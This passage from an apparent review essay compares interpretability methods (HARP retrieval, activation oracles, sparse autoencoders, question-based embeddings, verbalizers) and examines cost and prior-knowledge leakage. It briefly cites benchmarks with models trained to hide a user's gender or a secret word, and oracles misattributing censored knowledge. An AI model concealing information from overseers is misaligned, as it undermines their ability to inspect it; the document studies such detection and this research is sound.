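The picture of a dog on a lawn from the SpLiCE example had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the agent builds the direction (1, 0, 0) from examples of dogs, the remainder is (0, 0.6, 0), and the next search finds grass. SpLiCE left the same remainder when its vocabulary lacked the word "grass", but HARP can then search for what the remainder means.

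But the result depends on the examples chosen in step 3. If every retrieved example shows a dog on a lawn, and the agent averages them without subtracting anything, the direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the remainder is zero, so the agent would report one concept instead of two. Concepts that usually occur together are hard to separate unless the agent finds a good contrast. Under its instructions, the agent must also produce a fixed number of concepts, and must accept a concept that fails the check in step 5 if further attempts don't help.

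### The comparison with trained tools

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public SAE for the same model and with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the subject model and put placeholders in its prompt. At each placeholder, they add an activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

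$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

They then train the oracle on about a million examples. These are questions about the instructions the subject model received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation. Users can then ask it any question in ordinary language. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in this work, lists as a limitation that an oracle answers only the questions people think to ask, while an SAE can in principle reveal meanings nobody was looking for.

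For the discovery test, Balasubramanian and Feizi took 200 bill summaries and 200 Wikipedia passages from the collections Movva and colleagues had used. They averaged the activations over each text and had each method name five concepts in the average. GPT-5-mini then judged how much of the text's main content the five concepts covered. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times the SAE's and 1.6 times the oracle's. HARP also scored highest when the judge compared the concepts with human-written lists. Of the oracle's later concepts, 24% on bills and 31% on Wikipedia nearly duplicated an earlier one.

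HARP at first failed on the bills because its database contained so few legal documents that no stored activation near the target captured what a bill was about. Adding a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, solved the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi present this as an advantage over an SAE or an oracle, which would need retraining. It is an advantage for users who know what is missing, but Balasubramanian and Feizi knew because they had the bills and could see that the answers were poor. With an unfamiliar representation, the agent would still return five concepts, and the output might not show that the right examples were absent. Although HARP doesn't need a list of words, its results still depend on which documents are in the database. The bills result also compares a database extended for the test with two tools that were left unchanged.

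### Is retrieval enough?

Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude from these and other tests that current trained tools don't yet extract significant insights that retrieval from their training data can't recover. The table shows the other tests. The hard negatives are texts on a related topic that avoid the concept.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE | Does HARP search its database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
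| Detecting a given concept, all negatives (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | No |
| Detecting a given concept, hard negatives (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | No |
| Guessing a user's gender from a model trained to hide it | 94% | 91% | 72% | No |
| Guessing a secret word from a model trained to hide it | 73% | 80% | 51% | Yes |

The last column matters a great deal for the conclusion because the agent detects concepts without any retrieval. It writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, runs them through the subject model and subtracts one average from the other. This is a simple probe for a known concept. Its success fits Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are weak at such tasks, but it does not show whether a database can replace training. Only the discovery test and the secret words test that, and the oracle won on the secret words.

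Balasubramanian and Feizi reply that HARP came close with a single search, which they call direct evidence that the oracle's advantage is largely due to retrieval. But two methods can get similar scores in different ways. The scoring also helped retrieval, because related words such as "music" for "song" counted as correct, and retrieved snippets are good at revealing a theme. Still, the result weakens one argument for oracles. Karvonen and colleagues treat success on hidden information as a sign of general ability, but a single lookup is enough for much of that success.

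*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) independently supports the idea that oracles rely on nearby text. It attributes many of their apparent successes to *text inversion*, in which the oracle infers the surrounding text and answers from that. If so, an agent that reads similar snippets is doing something comparable.

The tests also made the oracle's task harder than necessary. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the original kind of oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. In the discovery test, the oracle received one average for the whole passage. An average retains something of every token, so the handicap isn't the same, but Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracle on separate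 activations, not averages. In the detection test, HARP scored every token and took the maximum, while the oracle again received an average, in which a concept mentioned once can easily disappear. Better oracles were also possible. Bauer and colleagues raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435 by using better training data, several layers of input and a stronger injected signal.

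The SAE had similar problems, since it also had to interpret an average and its output depended on labels from Neuronpedia, whose default explanations did poorly in He and colleagues' tests. Its low coverage does not necessarily contradict Peng and colleagues, even though naming the main concepts in a passage is discovery by their definition. Movva and colleagues had trained their SAEs on the collection they were studying, while Balasubramanian and Feizi used a general one. Balasubramanian and Feizi's result is therefore a stronger warning about ready-made SAEs with ready-made labels than about SAEs in general.

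The scores also partly measure how well each method's wording suits the judge, GPT-5-mini. Its instructions call for low scores for generic concepts, such as "phrases related to legal definitions" and "references to legislative actions". This is reasonable because such phrases fit almost any bill, but they are also typical of SAE labels. HARP's instructions include sample concepts at the desired level, among them "Law and Crime", "Warfare" and "Castles". The oracle's prompt specified the number and type of concepts to return, which may or may not have helped as much.

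Balasubramanian and Feizi omit error bars, saying they are much smaller than the differences. That is hard to accept without seeing them for the hard negatives, because there were only 48 across ten concepts.

The most basic gap is that HARP never searched the training data of either tool it was compared with. Its documents came from a general collection, with legal texts added later, so the experiments show that a modest database and a capable agent can compete with these two tools. Anyone proposing a new trained explainer should therefore probably include HARP as a baseline. Testing the larger claim would require indexing the oracle's training examples and comparing its answers with the agent's on each question. The informative cases would be those where the oracle is right but the index contains nothing relevant.

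## What the search costs, and whether asking broad questions first helps

HARP explains one activation at a time, so it needs only a handful of searches. Asking questions about a whole collection of texts takes far more computation, because *m* questions about *n* texts need *m* × *n* answers. Benara and colleagues make a separate call to a language model for each answer. Their 674 questions about roughly 159,000 ten-word podcast snippets require about 107 million answers, and reproducing all their experiments takes about four days on 64 GPUs. Cutting the list to 29 questions reduces computation only in later use, because the regression that picked the 29 needed answers to all 674.

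There are ways to make each answer cheaper. The language model can process a text once and reuse the intermediate results for every question about it, or it can answer several questions in one reply. Sun and colleagues put 20 questions in each prompt. Even so, they estimate that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million texts in MS MARCO, a standard search collection, would take 4.4 billion prompts. It would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and about $7.3 million with GPT-4o. (Their scores for sentence similarity level off at around 3,000 questions, so for that task most of the money would buy very little.)

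The cheaper estimate works out at about $2.80 per million answers, though prices change and longer texts cost more. At that rate, a search with 10 million answers would cost about $28. That is a small expense for a one-time search, but cost becomes a major concern if the collection has millions of texts, the questions need an expensive model, or a generator needs new scores after every round of training.

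### Training a cheap answerer

Sun and colleagues avoid most of this cost with small classifiers (the "MBQA" half of their system's name) that predict GPT-4o-mini's answers from AnglE's vectors. To train each classifier, they need GPT-4o-mini's answers for only 1,000 texts, half of them from the cluster that produced the question. AnglE stays fixed, so each new text needs one pass through it and then a tiny calculation per question.

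The 10 million training answers cost about $31. Training takes 36 hours and processing MS MARCO takes another 90, on a single old graphics card that rents for 8 cents an hour. The total is $41 instead of $244,551. The number of training answers doesn't depend on the collection's size, so the saving is greater for larger collections. GPT-4o-mini gives 8,800 times fewer answers for MS MARCO and ten times fewer for a collection of 10,000 texts, but there is no saving for a collection of 1,000.

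This remedy can mislead anyone studying an embedding. If the subject model is AnglE, the classifier's answers, including its mistakes, depend only on AnglE's vector. A researcher who fits a probe to these answers is testing whether one probe can reproduce another's output. The probe could score highly even if the large language model's own answers can't be recovered from the vector. The questions therefore have to be answered from the text without using that vector. Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to read a snippet and answer all 674 questions in one pass. Its answers matched the large model's 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation with brain responses fell only from 0.114 to 0.113.

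That result offers only limited reassurance for a concept search, because each prediction of a brain response combines many questions and snippets, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. A search scores each question separately, and when a concept is rare, wrong yes answers can outnumber correct ones. Sun and colleagues' classifiers find 97% of the true yes answers and, by my calculation from their test results, wrongly answer yes for about 4.5% of the other texts. If a concept is present in 1% of texts and the error rates stay the same, only about 18% of the yes answers will be right. A sensible compromise is to use the classifiers to discard unpromising questions and a language model to check the rest.

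People who label training data for language models have run into the same problem. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having a language model judge every document in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million, and trains classifiers on a labelled subset instead. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) gives most of the labelling to small models, which cuts calls to a large model by over 60% for sentiment and over 70% for toxicity. But sentiment and toxicity are standard tasks that small models have already been trained for, and no small model has been trained for a question that a proposer has just written.

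### Paying once for a sparse autoencoder

An SAE can check a text for thousands of features in one pass, but the user can't choose which features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one to label any collection of texts. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and an SAE that Goodfire trained on one of the model's layers turns each token's activation into feature strengths. The method keeps each feature's highest strength in the text. The SAE has 61,521 labelled features, so 10,000 texts yield 615 million rough yes/no answers about whether a feature is present, without putting any questions to a language model.

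To find out how one collection differs from another, Jiang and colleagues count how often each feature appears in each collection and take the 200 features whose frequencies differ most. A language model writes new labels for these features, since the old ones can be poor, and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. The researchers then use another prompt to check each hypothesis against the texts. When they compared Grok-4's replies with those of nine other models, for example, they found that Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities in the prompt 20 percentage points more often.

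In the baselines, a language model compared the replies to each prompt directly, and the differences it listed were then summarised or clustered. The baselines used 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE method, including those used for relabelling. The difference is largest when there are many models to compare, because the SAE's output for a reply can be reused, while the baselines have to process the reply again for each comparison. The token counts exclude training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done. Someone who needs a new SAE for an unusual collection would have to count that training too.

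The cheaper method also found larger differences on average in the comparisons between models. Results were mixed on collections with known differences, where a judge gave 1 for the right difference, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. For replies rewritten in 13 different tones, the SAE averaged 0.80, and giving both collections to GPT-5 averaged 0.78. For film genres, GPT-5 scored higher, 0.90 to 0.75. The SAE also had an easier task, because the judge saw its top five features and could score the closest match, while GPT-5 gave only one sentence.

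An SAE's strength is that it covers every feature in its dictionary. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations by checking which features appeared together. A language model that read all the texts at once found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. There are nearly 1.9 billion possible pairs of features, too many to ask a language model about one by one.

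In a study of an embedding, the reader model's SAE features could replace both the proposer and the answerer. One would fit a probe from the subject model's vectors to each feature, then get a language model's answers only for the features with high scores. But the search would again be limited to a fixed list, since it couldn't find a concept that the SAE didn't learn.

### What a question is worth

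All these remedies reduce the work needed to answer each question. The alternative is to ask fewer, more informative questions, as a good player does in Twenty Questions.

*Expected information gain* measures how much a question will reduce uncertainty on average, before anyone knows the answer. If *N* possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits. For a yes/no question that always gets the correct answer, and gets a yes with probability *p*, the expected gain is

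$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p).$$

Suppose a player has to find one of 16 objects, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question whose answer is yes for eight of the objects gives exactly 1 bit either way. If the answer is yes for only one object, the question gives all 4 bits one time in 16. Otherwise 15 objects remain and it gives 0.09 bits, so the average is about 0.34 bits. Halving the remaining objects each time finds the right one in four questions, while naming them one by one takes 8.4 on average.

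The same formula applies to a collection of texts. If a broad question is true of 20% of them, each answer provides 0.72 bits about the text. If a specific question is true of 0.8%, each answer provides only 0.07 bits, because it is nearly always no. But if the specific question is asked only about texts already known to be about its general subject, and a fifth of those get a yes, each answer again provides 0.72 bits. This is the basic argument for *coarse-to-fine search*, which asks broad questions first and then asks specific ones only about the texts that got a yes.

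### Does information gain predict efficient questioning?

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on language models. One model, the Guesser, has up to 50 turns to identify a hidden object by questioning another model, the Oracle. The object is one of 858 everyday objects, but the Guesser doesn't get a list of them. A third model checks that each question follows the rules.

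Without a list, there is no obvious set of possibilities to count, so Hutson and colleagues measure the gain in two ways. The simpler way is to start with the objects in ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts, and remove those that don't fit the Oracle's answer. The gain is $\log_2(|D_t| / |D_{t+1}|)$, where $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ are the sets of objects left before and after the answer. Going from 400 objects to 100 gains 2 bits.

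The other measure, which they call Bayesian, tracks beliefs about properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". After each answer, a language model lists the properties that the answer supports, with a strength for each, and a formula updates the probability of every property. If a property *c* has probability $p_{\text{old}}(c)$ before the answer and $p_{\text{new}}(c)$ after it, the gain is

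$$\sum_c p_{\text{new}}(c) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(c)}{p_{\text{old}}(c)},$$

where any old probability below $10^{-12}$ counts as $10^{-12}$.

With Llama 3.3 70B in all roles, games were 43% shorter when gain was one standard deviation higher on the Bayesian measure, and 19% shorter when it was one standard deviation higher on the ConceptNet measure.

This relation is partly arithmetic, because the same total gain spread over fewer questions gives a higher average. If two games both narrow 1,024 candidates down to one, and one takes five questions while the other takes ten, the average gains must be 2 bits and 1 bit. The Bayesian measure is high mostly for answers that bring up something new. A property that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.14 to the sum (with natural logarithms), but one that appears for the first time at 0.2 adds about 5.2, because its earlier probability counts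 as $10^{-12}$. Both measures give a question's actual gain, which can be calculated only after the answer, so a player can't use them to choose which question to ask.

Hutson and colleagues' experiments with changed rules are more useful. They had noticed that the Guesser often got stuck asking near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, in New York or in Germany. When they banned two questions of the same type in a row, the success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. When they allowed only open questions, such as "What material is it made of?", apart from final guesses, it rose to 97.4%. Under the open-question rule, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 64.1% to 98.5%.

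For concept search, these results support asking varied questions more than starting with broad ones. Category questions, such as "Is it an instrument?", had almost exactly average gains on both measures, while questions about attributes such as size or material did best. The success of open questions also suggests a cheaper method, in which a language model reads a text once and lists which of 40 broad subjects it covers, instead of answering 40 separate questions.

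### A hierarchy of questions

A coarse-to-fine search needs broad questions with specific ones beneath them. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, build such a hierarchy by extending Sun and colleagues' method:

1. Sort 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters by their AnglE embeddings. Split each cluster into five, and do this twice more. The four levels have 40, 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters. (A few third-level clusters were too small to split.)
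2. At every level, show GPT-4o-mini texts from inside and outside each cluster and ask for questions that separate them. The top level uses twice as many examples as the bottom one, since a few texts could easily come from one corner of a broad cluster.
3. Filter the questions with the same quality rule as before and remove near-duplicates. This leaves 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.
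4. Link each question to a broader one from the parent cluster.

In the last step, GPT-4o-mini turns the questions into statements. A smaller model then estimates the probability that the specific statement *entails* each broader one, meaning that the broader one must be true if the specific one is. The broader question with the highest probability becomes the specific question's parent. For example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?"

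The links are meant to reduce the number of questions a person has to read to see why two texts count as similar, by replacing several specific questions with one broad question. The similarity score still comes from the specific answers, so only the explanation becomes less detailed.

The table gives average scores, on the usual 0–100 scales, for embeddings made from each level's answers. The last row is from Oda and colleagues' own run of Sun and colleagues' method. Their version keeps more questions than the original.

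| Questions from | Clusters | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 200 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 1,000 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 4,996 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Single clustering | 5,000 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |

Oda and colleagues recommend the third level as the best balance between performance and the number of questions to read. It has a quarter as many questions as the fourth and scores only half a point lower in sentence similarity and about one point lower in clustering. I agree for those two tasks, but the score for retrieval, which depends more on details, drops by more than four points.

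Deeper levels have more questions, and those questions are more specific. To separate the two effects, Oda and colleagues randomly sampled questions from the deeper levels so that every level had the same number. The result depended on how high a classifier's output probability had to be to count as a yes. With a threshold of 0.3, broad and specific questions did about equally well on sentence similarity. With a threshold of 0.7, broad questions did better, most clearly when there were few questions.

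Oda and colleagues' explanation matches the calculation with bits. At a strict threshold, the answer to a specific question is nearly always no, so it contains little information. At a lenient threshold, the classifiers also answer yes for loosely related texts, which in effect makes the specific questions broader. But random sampling is a poor way to choose a few specific questions. Benara and colleagues chose their 29 questions by using a regression to find the most useful ones, and a selection like that might reduce or remove the advantage of broad questions.

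The hierarchy doesn't reduce the work of answering questions, because small networks still answer every question at every level. Writing the questions takes slightly more work than before, because there are 6,236 clusters instead of 5,000. The hierarchy makes it possible to search with broad questions first and then narrower ones, but Oda and colleagues didn't run such a search.

### What a tree would save

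Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts and wants to know which of 1,000 specific concepts an embedding records. A flat search requires answering one question per concept for every text, which takes 10 million answers.

The questions can also form a tree, with 40 broad questions at the top, five children for each, and five more under each child, which gives levels of 40, 200 and 1,000 questions. The search asks the 40 broad questions about all 10,000 texts, which takes 400,000 answers, and scores each question against the embedding. It keeps the best ten and asks their 50 children, but only about the texts that got a yes for the parent. If that is a fifth of the texts, each child needs 2,000 answers, or 100,000 in all. The search again keeps the best ten and asks their 50 children about a fifth of those 2,000 texts, which takes 50 × 400 = 20,000 answers. The total is 520,000 answers, about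 a nineteenth of what the flat search needs.

There are two separate savings here, one from dropping questions and one from dropping texts:

| Search | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Every question about every text | 10,000,000 |
| Keep ten questions per level, ask about every text | 1,400,000 |
| Keep every question, ask only where the parent got a yes | 1,200,000 |
| Both | 520,000 |

It would be fairer to compare the tree with a flat search that also uses 520,000 answers, which is enough to put all 1,000 questions to a random sample of 520 texts. This would work well for common concepts, and the tree would be unnecessary. But a concept present in 0.8% of texts would appear in only about four of the 520, while the tree's last level would include all 80 texts with the concept and 320 related texts without it. If the embedding didn't record the concept, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a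 standard deviation of about 0.14 in the random sample and 0.04 in the tree's 400 texts. (Setting some texts aside to fit the probe would make both figures larger.) So the tree's main benefit is that it can test rare concepts properly.

The two scores also measure slightly different things. In a flat search, a question about vaccines gets a high score if the embedding separates texts on vaccines from all other texts, and an embedding that records only health in general would do fairly well. In the tree, the other texts are also about health, so the score shows whether the embedding records anything more specific. Researchers usually want to know this, but scores from different levels aren't comparable because the comparison texts change.

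### What it might miss

The search can find a specific concept only if it keeps the right parent at both cuts. If it keeps the right parent with probability 0.8 at each cut, it finds the concept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. It misses the other 36% of concepts, and the results don't show that they are missing, because no question about them is ever asked. With a third cut, the share found would fall to 51%.

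The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the true value could be much lower for some embeddings. An embedding can record dogs even if "Does the text mention an animal?" gets a low score, unlike in Twenty Questions, where learning that the object isn't an animal rules out dogs. Imagine that one number in the embedding is 2 for texts about dogs, −2 for texts about horses and 0 for texts without animals. If the dog and horse texts are equally common, a probe that uses this number gets an AUC of 1 for dogs but only 0.5 for animals, because it ranks one of the two groups above the texts without animals and the other below them. A coarse-to-fine search would discard animals at the first cut and never ask about dogs.

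An and Yang (2026), in *MOOSE-Copilot*, argue the opposite for a related problem. Part of their system for finding scientific hypotheses settles general choices, such as the mechanism of a chemical reaction, before details such as temperature. They argue that this reduces the number of options at each step and also makes the search less likely to get stuck on a version that looks good by accident. Their reason is that the value of a general choice is roughly an average over the detailed versions beneath it, so it is less erratic than the value of any single version.

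Averaging helps when most children of a good parent are also good, but hurts when one excellent child has four poor siblings, as in the dog example. It would take experiments to learn which case is more common in embeddings. The answer may be different for topics, which embeddings tend to group neatly, than for oddities like British spelling or broken Unicode, which have no obvious parent.

An and Yang also measured how much the results depend on choosing the right branch. On questions from 51 published papers, their system recovered 12.74% of the elements of the true hypotheses when it ranked its own candidates before going into detail. When a judge that had seen the true hypothesis did the ranking, the figure rose to 18.26%. No real search has such a judge, so 18.26% is an upper limit on what better ranking could achieve. The difference still shows that a good search at the detailed level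 can't make up for choosing the wrong branch.

Dropping texts can also cause errors. It is safe only if every text with the specific concept also gets a yes for the parent question, which is what entailment means. Oda and colleagues' links are decent but imperfect. For many pairs of levels, the model that had chosen the links rated the specific question as entailing its broader counterpart in more than 67% of cases. In one of their examples, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" has a parent about physical or anatomical concepts. A history lesson fits the first question but not the second, so the search would drop it before reaching the first question.

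This kind of loss is usually milder. If the answerer wrongly says no to the parent question one time in ten, two levels of filtering leave about 65 of the 80 texts with the concept, which is enough for a usable score. If a cut removes the parent question, nothing is left. Judging by the table, a better design for this example is to keep every question and drop only texts. This needs 1.2 million answers, an eighth as many as the flat search, and no concept is lost because its parent scored badly. At $2.80 per million, the extra 680,000 answers would cost about $2. Harsh cuts make sense only when answers are expensive or the tree is much larger. Keeping twenty questions per level instead of ten is also cheap, at 640,000 answers in total.

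### Who gains from this

The savings matter most to methods that need a language model's answer for every question and text. Once a prompted language model has written the questions, answering them takes most of the remaining compute. Trained generators could save even more. Xiang and colleagues' generator wrote 208,000 descriptions over ten rounds of training. CLIP could score these with little compute, but if each had needed a language model's answers about 100 texts, training would have taken about 21 million answers. Using a coarse-to-fine search would also require changing the generator's reward, which discourages the broad descriptions that such a search starts with.

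Asking broad questions first helps little with a fixed list when the subject model can embed the concept names, because each score is then a simple multiplication. Simhi and Markovitch move from broad Wikipedia categories to narrower ones, but mainly to keep the list short and relevant. Methods that start from the geometry of the embeddings need few answers until the naming step, where HypotheSAEs checks each name on only 200 texts. HARP's repeated projection also narrows the search step by step, but it removes whatever it has already found, whether broad or specific.

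Whether broad questions help overall depends on the survival probability, which none of these studies measured. In a simple experiment, a researcher would take one embedding and the questions from the top three levels of Oda and colleagues' hierarchy. They would run a flat search over the 3,462 specific questions and note which ones score best on held-out texts, then run a tree search with the same answerer and count how many of those it finds. A flat search on a random sample, using as many answers as the tree search, would show whether the tree was worth building. The embedding should not be AnglE, because the hierarchy was built from AnglE's clusters, which would probably make the parent questions look better than they are. With 10,000 short texts, the full flat search would need about 35 million answers, or roughly $100 at the price in Sun and colleagues' estimate.

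## Whether a concept comes from the representation or from the language model's prior knowledge

Nearly every search described so far uses a language model with extensive prior knowledge of health, birds and school maths. Suppose a vector records only that a text is about penguins. A language model that infers this from the vector may add that the text describes a cold place. This guess will often be right, even though the vector contains nothing about temperature. This is *prior knowledge leakage*, which makes a search look more successful than it is. The knowledge can come from the proposer, from the model that answers questions or explains activations, or from the judge that rates the result.

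### Proposers, explainers and judges

If someone tells a language model that a dataset contains photographs of cardinals and blue jays, it can list "red crest" and "blue wings" without seeing a picture. Xiang and colleagues point out that LaBo and LF-CBM, two earlier methods for building readable image classifiers, also use class names to generate their concepts. This is reasonable for building a readable classifier for known categories. But the list is poor evidence of what an image model has discovered, because the language model would have included "red crest" whatever the image model had learned.

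Class names don't guarantee useful concepts. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on iNaturalist, LaBo, which uses class names, reached 42.7% accuracy, while their own generator reached 71.2% without the names and before any training. Withholding the names only partly prevents the use of prior knowledge, since a model that recognises a cardinal in a photograph can still write what it knows about cardinals.

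The explainer route matters when a language model reads activations. Activations often contain enough information to rebuild the text that produced them, so an explainer can in effect recover the text and then answer from its own prior knowledge. If it infers that the text was about a New Zealand coin, it can name the New Zealand dollar whether or not the subject model encodes any knowledge of that currency. In an ordinary concept search, answering from the text is harmless because the answerer is meant to do that, and a separate rule compares the answers with the vectors. It becomes a problem when the answer itself counts as evidence about the subject model.

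Judges can inflate scores when they reward any description that sounds right. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have a model answer maths problems without writing out any reasoning. A language model then judges whether a description of the activation just before the answer mentions a technique that is plausible for the problem. "Using Vieta's formula" would pass for a suitable problem even if the model had reached its answer in some other way. It is hard to tell how much this inflates the scores, but an easy check is to give the judge descriptions of activations from other, similar problems and see how many pass.

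### The privileged-information study

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested the explainer route in detail in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested whether a *verbalizer*, a language model that turns activations into text, provides privileged information. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

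The study tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt. It tries each layer in turn, and its result counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the right answer. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of all the tokens at one layer. Activation oracles use the same kind of training.

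The questions came from earlier evaluations and covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the language model the question and the original text, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

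LIT did better than the baseline on some kinds of question and worse on others, but overall the activations gave no advantage. LIT never saw the text, so it must have got information about the text from the activations. But a high score on these questions can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then trained one model to rebuild the text from a single layer of Llama's activations, and gave a second model only the rebuilt text and the question. The second model also averaged 0.64, by my calculation from their results. So recovering the text is enough to explain LIT's score, although the experiment can't show that LIT works this way.

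Using a verbalizer from a different model family, so that it doesn't share the subject model's knowledge, has mostly failed. When Ministral read Llama's activations using LIT, average accuracy was 0.08, compared with about 0.6 when Llama read its own. For a passage on paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral gave Japan as the country of origin. These results are better evidence of the difficulty of reading another family's activations than of anything about leakage, but they leave researchers with verbalizers whose knowledge largely overlaps with the subject model's.

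The most informative tests used invented people. Li and colleagues made up 72 of them, each with six attributes such as a country and a favourite sport. They trained the subject model, but not the verbalizer, on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. The subject model then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to name the person's attributes from the subject model's activations. The data came in three versions, and the table shows accuracy for the person's country with Llama.

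| Version | Example | Text only | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT does twice as well as the baseline in the plausible version, but results from the shuffled version suggest that this advantage doesn't come from privileged information. For the shuffled version, Li and colleagues also scored LIT's answers against the original, plausible countries, and 94% matched. (Oddly, this is higher than the 72% for the subject model that had learned those countries.) So LIT was answering "Pakistan" about a model that had learned "France". Most likely, it recovered the name from the activations and predicted the country from the name.

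Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled data, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but it gets one attempt per layer. When Li and colleagues gave a model without access to the activations the same number of attempts, it scored 0.19 on both.

They also reversed the roles by training the verbalizer, rather than the subject model, on the fantasy facts. The activations then can't contain the facts, so a faithful verbalizer should score zero. Across the six attributes, LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Lucky guesses probably account for part of these scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a verbalizer that only reported what the activations contained wouldn't guess.

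Li and colleagues conclude that the earlier benchmarks can't support claims about privileged information, and that verbalizers' descriptions often come from their own knowledge. They still consider verbalizers promising, but call for tests based on knowledge that only the subject model has.

The shuffled result supports this conclusion better than the zeros for the fantasy version do. The subject model could name a fantasy person's country 86% of the time when prompted for it, but this doesn't show that the country was present in the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't prompt for it. In a related experiment with more people and fewer possible values, a linear probe trained on such activations averaged only about 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to read from them by any method. This explanation doesn't work for the shuffled version, where LIT gave specific answers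 that contradicted what the subject model had learned.

A question can also leak its own answer. Li and colleagues gave LIT the activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and added to their question that the currency must be the shekel. LIT answered that it was the shekel.

### Replies from research on activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles recovered biographical facts and other information that researchers had trained into a subject model. This information didn't appear in the input text, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from a model altered in this way. Training the oracles on more varied data improved the results. LIT's failures may therefore be partly due to narrow training rather than a limit on what verbalizers can do.

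Other findings fit the leakage explanation better. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle may have learned facts that the subject model won't state, so an answer containing them can seem to show that the subject model is withholding them, even if they came from the oracle.

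The training data may encourage the problem. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on similar experiments, reports that about 600,000 of the original oracle's million training examples required it to identify words before or after a given position. An oracle trained on these examples learns to recover text. Bauer and colleagues tried to avoid this by designing training questions that an oracle couldn't answer from recovered text alone. They report modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invented claims.

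### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train a verbalizer to write text from which a second model can rebuild the activation. This seems to be a built-in safeguard against guesswork, because the second model shouldn't be able to rebuild the activation from guessed text. The dispute is over how much a successful reconstruction proves.

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a similar method, developed independently. The method turned each of 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B into a description and then back into a vector. In 95.7% of cases, the original activation was the closest of the 1,000 to the new vector. But when GPT-5 used the descriptions to answer simple yes/no questions about the texts, it was less accurate than linear probes on the same activations. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the activation at the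 last token.

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| About sports? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

Training on text in several languages raised the last score to 78.5%, still far below the probe's. Probes have an advantage because they learn from labelled examples of the property being tested, while the description covers only what the verbalizer mentions. The two results are compatible because picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a description with the right topic and sentence structure can supply even if it gets many details wrong. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

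The post also points out that a verbalizer can add its own reasoning. For example, if it recovers a maths problem from an activation, it may solve the problem while writing the description, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the subject model had already solved it. In the post's arithmetic test, by contrast, the verbalizer never gave the exact answer to problems with two-digit answers, even though a linear probe could read the first digit from the same activations every time.

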